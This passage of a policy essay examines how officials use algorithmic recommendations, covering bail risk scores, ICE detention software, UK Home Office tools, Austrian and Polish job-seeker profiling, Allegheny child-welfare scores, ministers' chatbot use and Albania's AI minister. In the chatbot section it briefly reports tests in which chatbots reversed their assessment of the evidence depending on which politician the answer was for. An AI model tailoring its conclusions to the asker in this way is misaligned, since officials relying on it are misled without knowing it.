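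The paper's model differs from the example only in that the judge chooses between money bail and no money bail, and some defendants can pay. The cost of detention therefore has to be multiplied by the chance that money bail leads to detention, which the example sets at 100%. If half of defendants could pay, the cut-off would start at 12.5% and rise to about 18%. The gap would be smaller in percentage points than in the example, but the proportional rise would be the same.

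In the model, Albright also assumes that a judge who demands money faces no consequences if the defendant pays and then commits a crime, because demanding money will look like the right decision. One of Albright's examples suggests this is too simple. After a man released on low bail killed someone, the Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

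The model's prediction can be tested against the records. If a recommendation only passes on information, it should not change the decisions of judges who already know the risk level. If it also reduces the consequences of a mistake for judges, lenient decisions should increase where the recommendation applies and stay the same where it doesn't. The Kentucky records fit the second prediction.

But the court records don't measure blame, and Albright's direct evidence about liability is anecdotal. For instance, judges in New York often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. The pattern could also have other explanations. Kentucky's recommendation was part of a statute, so judges may simply have done what the legislature asked. They also had to give a reason for rejecting the recommendation but not for following it. Albright's summary for the Federal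 Reserve Bank of Minneapolis refers only to "the cost of certain decisions", which is broad enough to cover this.

The misdemeanour cases give some support to these alternatives. Judges presumably have the least to fear from releasing people with no risk factors, but the recommendation moved decisions about them by as many points as decisions about everyone else. Fear of blame may therefore be only part of the explanation.

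For the benefits office, the size of the effect may matter more than its cause. If the officer's screen has always shown a mismatch score and the agency adds "recommend: suspend payment", she may well suspend more claims on the same evidence, even if the agency keeps calling the system a tool.

### Immigration officers in the United States

Judges are more independent than most officials. The benefits officer answers to a manager, so she is more like an officer of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains people it may deport. ICE officers use software that assesses whether someone is dangerous or likely to flee. Until June 2017, the software could recommend detention, recommend release or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then removed the option of recommending release and made referrals much rarer. After that, the software recommended detention in more than nine out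 of ten cases.

Hausman (2025) found in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* that releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers rejected the new detention recommendations only slightly more often than the old ones, and their supervisors became more likely to overrule those rejections.

Hausman's evidence about the effect of recommendations is weaker than Albright's, because ICE changed the software's flight-risk scores at the same time as its recommendations. Officers may have responded to the higher scores or to the recommendations to detain, and Hausman could not measure how much each change contributed. Still, ICE had in effect made its detention policy stricter by editing its software, without having to announce the change.

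Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the recommendations to release people but almost no recommendations to detain them. They have remained reluctant to release people against the software's advice. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released only 3% of the 339,478 people whom the software recommended detaining, according to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*. The department's inspector general sampled the records of those releases and found that 71% lacked sufficient justification. Better records would be useful, but expecting an audit of releases gives officers another reason to detain people.

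Officers also influenced the software. *The Human Factor*, a study of how ICE revised the system, found that officers disagreed with low-risk and high-risk classifications at very different rates, and that later versions scored people more harshly. It concludes that the updates accommodated a punitive bias among officers and supervisors. An agency that treats overrides as corrections could make its system worse, unless it first checks whether the officials who disagreed were right.

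### Whether overrides improve decisions

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. In each case, the judge had a report that showed two risk scores and a recommendation. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. These figures count everyone who left jail before trial as released, including those who paid money bail.

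The recommendations appeared to influence judges' decisions. The release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention. But the risk score on the report also rose from 5 to 6 at that point, so the drop combines the effects of the score and the recommendation. Albright used Kentucky records that predate the law to separate the two effects.

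Judging the overrides is difficult because nobody knows how a detained person would have behaved after release. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released almost everyone, and the behavior of the people they released shows roughly how the whole group would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people, so that a judge did not score badly merely for being lenient.

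About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random. Among the people whom the judges released, 15.9% missed court or faced a new arrest, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released. The margin of error is wide enough that these rates could be equal, but even equal rates would mean that the judges had no skill in choosing whom to detain.

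Judges may care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, so the researchers repeated the analysis with misconduct weighted by its cost to society. The result was almost the same (91%). They did not compare these judges with others who worked without an algorithm, so the study cannot show whether the advice made decisions better or worse.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and in similar cases. They seem to have done better because of how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious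 violent crime while on release.

An agency should therefore be careful about using labels or training to encourage officers to disagree with recommendations in general. The employer's letter is a good reason to override a suspension, but a vague impression that the claimant is honest may be no more reliable than chance.

### How judges describe their use of scores

Court records show what judges decided but not what they thought the advice was for. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts and watched hearings in one of them. Many of the judges described risk scores as just another tool in their toolkit. Calling something a tool usually implies that the person using it, here the judge, is solely responsible for the result.

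In practice, judges also used the scores to share responsibility. One judge admitted citing a score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". Most of the hearings Esthappan watched opened with a statement that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a moral assessment of the case instead. In one hearing, a judge interrupted a lawyer who was relying on a low score and detained the defendant because of the weapon involved.

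The judges feared news coverage of their decisions. In one county they spoke of a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making a decision today that would be in the paper tomorrow. They worried about releasing someone who then hurt somebody, but they saw no comparable public backlash for detaining someone harmless. If they are right, advice to release protects a judge more than advice to detain, because detention is already the safer choice for the judge's career.

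Judges also had reasons other than fear of blame for using scores. One found them most useful when there was no time to read the whole file. Esthappan also cites a national survey in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, while 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. Some judges may therefore follow advice they don't agree with, although the two questions were not quite the same.

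Interviews with 27 volunteers cannot show how common any of this is, and Esthappan did not measure how the scores affected decisions. But judges said in the interviews that they use scores as cover, and Albright's records contain no such statements.

### Expected and actual protection from blame

Algorithmic recommendations do not seem to give judges the protection from public blame that they expect. When Ozer and colleagues described a judge whose lenient decision led to a death, respondents blamed the judge no less if an algorithm had recommended leniency. Albright's model assumes that judges are blamed less in this situation.

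Judges could be wrong about the public. Few of them release someone who goes on to kill, so they have little chance to learn how people would react. And while a survey measures the average opinion of people asked to consider a case, a judge may worry about one reporter, an election opponent or the chief judge. A recommendation could protect the judge from any of these even if it left average opinion unchanged, for instance by making the story less interesting to a newspaper.

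Voters might also excuse a judge who followed a recommendation set by law but not one who followed software. Ozer and colleagues' respondents read about an algorithm, whereas Kentucky's judges could cite a statute. Researchers could test whether this matters by giving respondents the same fatal case and varying only whether the advice came from the legislature or from an algorithm. They could also ask judges to predict the answers, which would show whether judges overestimate how much the advice protects them from blame.

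A benefits officer answers mainly to her manager, so her agency largely controls how much a recommendation protects her from blame. If the agency reviews mistakes in the same way whether she followed the system or overrode it, the recommendation will protect her much less.

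## Systems in use: who is named responsible and how officials disagree

An agency decides how much work it takes for officials to disagree with its system. It designs the screen where officials accept or reject recommendations, and decides who must approve an override and who can correct a wrong record. These arrangements are easier to document than officials' beliefs, though the public record on most systems has large gaps.

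### IPIC at the UK Home Office

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which immigration cases its enforcement staff should consider next. The software's "business rules" include or exclude cases that meet certain conditions, and IPIC lists the results in order of priority. Managers can narrow the list, and a member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) records this account, which the Home Office gave during a dispute over disclosure.

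The Home Office describes IPIC as an assistant. It told the regulator that IPIC "provides recommendations only", that staff are encouraged to reject unsuitable ones, and that the caseworker always makes the final decision. The department sets no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject. After accepting a recommendation, staff must still enter it in the department's main casework systems before the action starts.

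The department also stresses that IPIC was not trained on data. Its own staff wrote the rules, so they can read and correct them. This avoids most of the difficulty Matthias saw in learning machines, and it leaves no outside developer to blame for a bad rule.

The training manuals show how a caseworker responds when IPIC recommends considering someone for "returns", the Home Office's word for removing people from the country. She can accept the recommendation by clicking a button and confirming, but she has to give reasons to reject it. She also has longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*. The campaign group, which obtained the material after a year of information requests, argues that caseworkers with targets and backlogs may approve recommendations simply because approval is less work.

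The Home Office could defend both differences. The people who write the rules can learn what they missed from the reasons staff give for rejecting a recommendation. An accepted recommendation may already have led to work on another system, so closing it sooner makes some sense. But the department does not learn why its staff trust a recommendation, and a manager who wanted to question a caseworker's judgement would find written reasons only for her rejections.

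The lack of targets for accepting and rejecting is of limited help, because a caseworker who has to clear a certain number of cases a day still has a reason to choose whichever is quicker.

However, the manuals show only how much work each choice takes, not that caseworkers accept bad recommendations because of it. Better evidence would be the time staff spend on each case, their rejection rate, and how often they accept recommendations that a careful second reader would reject. The Home Office says it checks all its data and business rules each year by taking a random sample. That could reveal a rule that selects the wrong people, but it does not test whether caseworkers notice such errors.

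### What IPIC recommends

The Home Office and Privacy International also disagree about what IPIC's recommendations are for. The department told the ICO that IPIC only recommends which case a caseworker should prioritise, "so as to progress that case towards some form of conclusion", and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International points out that the training materials mention recommendations about deportations, the conditions of immigration bail, and the scheme under which EU citizens could stay in Britain after Brexit. The ICO considered the same argument and did not agree that the materials showed a broader use.

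Both sides could be describing the same screen, because "Consider this man for return" identifies a file for the caseworker to open and also suggests what to do with it. The dispute over American border towers was similarly about whether the decision that matters is where to look or what to do afterwards. An enforcement office has to choose its cases somehow, and the Home Office says IPIC saves staff from searching for them. But if a rule selects people using wrong records, even a careful caseworker will spend her time on people who should not have been on the list.

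The same defence would be harder to make for another Home Office system, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT), because it recommends outcomes for people on immigration bail who wear GPS ankle tags. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, drawing on Privacy International's complaint, reports that an automated "harm score" determines the minimum time that someone must wear the tag. At quarterly reviews, the software also recommends whether the person should keep the tag or switch to a device that is not attached to the body. Officials used the EMRT in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day.

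### The complaint to the regulator

On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about both systems. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that unclear guidance and "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It argues that human review is inadequate, so some decisions may be solely automated. It also alleges that the Home Office never carried out a data protection impact assessment for the EMRT.

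The group wants the regulator to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with these tools. Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating and that the Home Office had been asked for comment, but printed no reply. The Home Office's answer on IPIC is therefore still its 2024 statement that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant. At the end of May 2026, Privacy International's page on the complaint recorded no outcome. In October, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, still listed IPIC among the systems that the government was trialling or using.

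The ICO accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC in the 2024 notice, but it only had to decide whether the department could withhold parts of its documents. It took its evidence about human review from the department's explanations and user guides, and it treated the requester's data protection arguments as largely irrelevant. Whether human involvement is meaningful under Article 22A depends on what caseworkers do with each file, which a user guide cannot establish.

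Secrecy also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for the rules. The Home Office argues that people who knew how it selects cases could arrange to look like a low priority, and the regulator agreed that this was likely enough to justify the redactions. The requester replied that people would need to know much more to do this, such as the weight the system gives to each factor. Neither argument rules out telling a migrant that a rule selected his case. Privacy International says migrants learn nothing about the algorithm. If so, someone wrongly selected would know only about the caseworker, who could become the moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a rule she did not write.

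### Officials who cannot correct the record

A caseworker can reject a recommendation without fixing the problem that caused it. If IPIC selected a man because his recorded immigration status was out of date, the same rule could select him again until someone corrects the record. Privacy International refers to thousands of cases in which immigration records had the wrong name, photograph or status.

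Mistakes became harder to correct in another Home Office system, the Helios watch lists used by border staff. Helios replaced an older system on 2 October 2024. A dedicated team had corrected mistakes in the old system in real time. Staff using Helios could not amend a record themselves and had to report the error to whoever owned the original data, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026).

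But the Home Office had set up no dedicated way to report errors. It also told staff not to include personal information in their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record that needed correcting. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old correction team, which no longer had the power to act on them. The department acknowledged that other staff might not have reported errors because they didn't know how. It did not introduce a temporary reporting system until 25 October 2025, more than a year after the launch.

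The ICO found that inaccurate information had led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks, and it reprimanded the Home Office in November 2026. The staff who sent the 87 requests had noticed the mistakes and wanted to correct them, but they lacked the power to do so, and training in critical thinking would not have given it to them. The case is not about a recommendation from an AI system, and it can be explained without automation bias.

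The benefits officer could be in the same position after reading the employer's letter. She might refuse to suspend the payment, then get the same recommendation next month because nobody had corrected the earnings figure.

### Job-seeker scores in Austria

Austria's public employment service included the assistant description in its software's name, the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System. The software estimated job-seekers' chances of finding work and grouped them as high, medium or low. The service planned to concentrate its more expensive support, such as training courses, on the middle group. Officially, the score was an aid, and the caseworker made the final decision on both the person's group and their support.

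The Austrian data protection authority did not think this was enough. In 2020 it prohibited the system from the start of 2021, partly because caseworkers might routinely adopt the score. The employment service replied that it had instructed and trained them not to. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the service in December 2020, accepting that the caseworkers would make the decisions.

In December 2023, the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside and sent the case back to the lower court. The European Court of Justice had just decided the SCHUFA case, so establishing that a caseworker had the final word was no longer enough. The lower court also had to find out how strongly the score determined what she did.

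That question was hard to answer because the employment service had tested the system but had not brought it into full use. The court now needed a record of caseworkers giving a job-seeker a different kind of support from the one the score implied. Neither the service's instructions on how caseworkers should behave nor the authority's fears about how they would behave could provide that. An agency in this position could collect such a record in a trial, by asking caseworkers to choose the support before and after seeing the score.

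### Override rates in Poland

Poland did use its system nationally. From 2014, job centre staff asked each unemployed person a fixed set of questions and entered the answers in a computer, which assigned one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could receive, and people with the third profile were eligible for very little. Staff could change the profile, so formally the computer's choice was only a proposal.

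Staff changed only about 0.6% of profiles, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a study by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Critics often cite this rate as proof that human review of algorithms is a formality.

The override rate shows that formal review corrected very few profiles, but not how many needed correcting or why staff left the others unchanged. The table describes two invented job centres with the same override rate and assumes that every change was right.

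| Per 1,000 profiles | Wrong profiles | Profiles staff changed | Wrong profiles that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job centre | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Second job centre | 100 | 6 | 94 |

Staff at the first centre reviewed the profiles perfectly, while those at the second missed nearly every mistake. Poland was probably closer to the second, since three profiles based on a short interview could hardly fit 99% of unemployed people. However, that is a judgement about the system, and the override rate does not support it.

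Even the second centre might not have had automation bias. Its staff could have been too busy to look for mistakes, or they could have spotted them but feared trouble with a supervisor if they made a change. The Panoptykon researchers mention both problems, along with a belief that the computer was objective. Only that belief is close to automation bias. An agency could address the other two by giving staff more time or stopping supervisors from penalising overrides, without changing what staff believe about the computer.

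Staff who disagreed with a profile could also change it without overriding the system, because it depended on the answers they typed in. An official who thought a client needed a training course could press the client to reconsider an answer, or enter the answer in a more favourable form, until the computer produced a profile that allowed the course. The record would then show complete agreement between the official and the system, and an override rate would not include the disagreement.

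Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling scheme in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year. The Tribunal held that the government should have put the rules about personal data in an act of parliament instead of a regulation, so the ruling does not settle whether the staff's review was adequate.

### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

Some officials do notice when a system is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the child's risk of later being removed from home. The county describes the score as support for the screener's decision, but it requires an investigation for the highest scores unless a supervisor approves an exception.

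For a time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

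They managed this without knowing about the fault, probably because they had other information. A screener hears the caller's allegations, which the score does not take into account, and can look up the family's history in the county's records. If a child has a low score but the caller describes a serious injury, the screener has a specific reason to doubt the score. Screeners also knew how to do the job before the score was introduced, so they had an idea of what a worrying case looked like without it.

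The faults were not randomly assigned, so the cases with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that made them easier to judge. The screeners also missed some errors. The finding describes a tendency across many calls, and a family could still have been investigated because of a wrong score.

Still, the case complicates the argument about IPIC's screens. Getting a supervisor's approval is surely more trouble than typing a reason, yet screeners departed from bad scores anyway. The extra effort may matter less when an official has strong evidence of her own and a supervisor who will listen. It probably matters most in doubtful cases, where she has only a suspicion and would need twenty minutes to confirm it. The benefits officer with the unopened letter doesn't even have a suspicion, because nothing on her screen gives her a reason for one.

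### Chatbots without an official role

IPIC and the Allegheny score have manuals, and someone decided at what point in the process officials would see their output. Officials often use chatbots in decisions without any such arrangement. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. AlgorithmWatch, the research organisation where Marsh works, asked for the prompts he had used in his official capacity. His ministry answered that he had not used any chatbots as minister.

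Both statements could be true if the minister regards this as private thinking, though Marsh points out that a minister's thoughts about policy are part of the job. The ministry's answer gives the chatbot no official role, so there is nothing to disclose and nobody has to check its influence. Describing a system in a way that takes it out of the public record has a bigger effect than choosing between "tool" and "partner".

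British records are slightly better. The government released seven simple questions that Peter Kyle had put to ChatGPT as technology secretary, including one about which podcasts to appear on. It then refused broader requests for officials' prompts as "vexatious". Its in-house assistant, Redbox, had over 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. By October the government was winding it down in favour of commercial products, which left very little time to study how civil servants used it.

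Chatbots also make it harder for officials to know that there is something to disagree with. Marsh describes small tests in which researchers changed details of a prompt, such as which politician the answer was for. Sometimes this reversed the chatbot's assessment of the evidence, even though the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. The tests do not show how often this happens in government, where researchers can rarely see the real prompts. But an official who asks once, on behalf of one minister, could check the facts in the answer carefully and still not learn that another minister's office would have received the opposite conclusion. Asking again without naming the minister would take a few seconds and might reveal the difference.

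### Digital employees in Shenzhen

The "digital employees" in Futian, a district of Shenzhen, have a more prominent title than any of these systems, but most of their known uses affect people's lives less. The district introduced 70 of them in February 2025, using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They draft and proofread documents, sort citizens' complaints and send each complaint to the right department.

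The district gave each digital employee a human "guardian", a member of staff who supervises it and answers for its work. At least on paper, this avoids the gap that Schmitz and Bryson call an ethics sink, because a resident whose complaint goes astray should be able to find the person responsible. Both the guardians and the official assurance that the systems only assist make them look more like tools with registered owners than like colleagues.

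It is less clear what a guardian can do. A parent or legal guardian is responsible for a child partly because she can control what the child does. A guardian in Futian might be able to correct the system's rules and switch it off, or might only be able to watch it and report problems to the people who run it. If she can only watch and report, she is responsible for a system she can't control, and officials in that position become crumple zones.

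The published accounts lack the details needed to settle this. They name the guardian's role but give little idea of how many outputs she has to check, how long she has, or how often she sends one back. Most of the figures the district has publicised are about speed and accuracy. The missing details are less alarming than they would be in a benefits office, because the stakes are low and a department that receives a complaint by mistake can usually redirect it. The arrangement would need a closer look if a digital employee began recommending which residents should lose a service.

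Few public bodies have given software such a formal position among their staff, so Futian would also be a good place to test Wiles and colleagues' idea that a label's credibility comes from this kind of position.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania gave an AI system, Diella, a seat in its cabinet. Diella began in early 2025 as a virtual assistant that helped people obtain official documents on the government's website. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would take over public procurement and rid it of corruption. A minister is an unusual kind of partner, because ministers normally instruct officials and answer to parliament for the results.

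Diella can do neither in any meaningful sense. The presidential decree that accompanied the appointment made Rama responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister. A member of parliament who wants an explanation for a bad contract therefore has to ask the prime minister, as she would if the government had bought software and called it a tool.

This answer is at least clear about who is responsible, but it may be too simple. Rama is unlikely to know why a system ranked one bidder above another. If he says Diella did it, the title has created the confusion that critics of "partner" expect. If he accepts responsibility for every tender, he is responsible by rank, and the people who set the scoring criteria can avoid scrutiny.

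Marsh, writing in April 2026, describes Diella as "designed to handle public procurement", which states its purpose. There is much less public information about whether it has evaluated real tenders, whether a procurement official can overrule it, and how she would do so. Without these details, Diella is not good evidence of how a title affects officials' decisions, in either direction. Marsh also mentions a lawsuit, ongoing at the time, over the claim that Diella's likeness belongs to an Albanian actress who had not consented to its use. That dispute does not affect who is responsible for a contract.

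### Changing the cost of disagreement

The most obvious change to a screen like IPIC's is to treat the accept and reject buttons alike. An agency could require reasons for both or for neither. Officials would work faster if they gave no reasons, but the agency would lose the information that helps it correct its rules. Requiring a full explanation for every decision would be slow, and officials would probably start pasting in the same sentence.

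A short factual record might work better. Before pressing either button, the benefits officer could mark which documents she had read and which one decided the matter. At ten seconds a claim, this would take her about 13 minutes in a day of 80 claims. It would also make the unopened letter hard to overlook, because she would have to leave its box empty. She could tick the box without reading the letter, but the agency's system could record whether she had opened it.

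There is little direct evidence for requiring officials to give reasons equally for following a recommendation and for departing from it. Forecasters made fewer adjustments when they had to explain them, which suggests that demanding reasons only for departures has an effect. Kentucky's judges also had to give reasons only for departing from the recommendation, but the recommendation was new too, so the records are not enough to tell how much the demand for a reason contributed. Allegheny's screeners show that people will put up with some inconvenience when they can see that a score is wrong.

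The Home Office could find out with a fairly simple trial. It could randomly assign caseworkers either to a screen that asks for reasons only when they reject a recommendation or to one that asks whether they accept or reject it. If caseworkers now reject 4% of recommendations, about 1,900 decisions on each screen would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%. The trial would need more in practice, because decisions by the same caseworker tend to resemble each other. It should also include old cases in which the right answer is known, because a higher rejection rate would be an improvement only if caseworkers were rejecting the bad recommendations.

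Officials should also have as much time to reverse an acceptance as a rejection, though this matters less. A caseworker who learns something new an hour after accepting a recommendation should be able to withdraw her acceptance as easily as a rejection. If another system has already started the action, the screen could show her whom to call.

Helios suggests a requirement that should come before any of these. An agency could refuse to launch a system until an official who finds a wrong record can report it, identify the person concerned, and learn when someone has corrected it. The benefits agency could test this in an afternoon by planting a false earnings figure in a dummy claim, asking an officer to get it corrected, and timing how long it takes.
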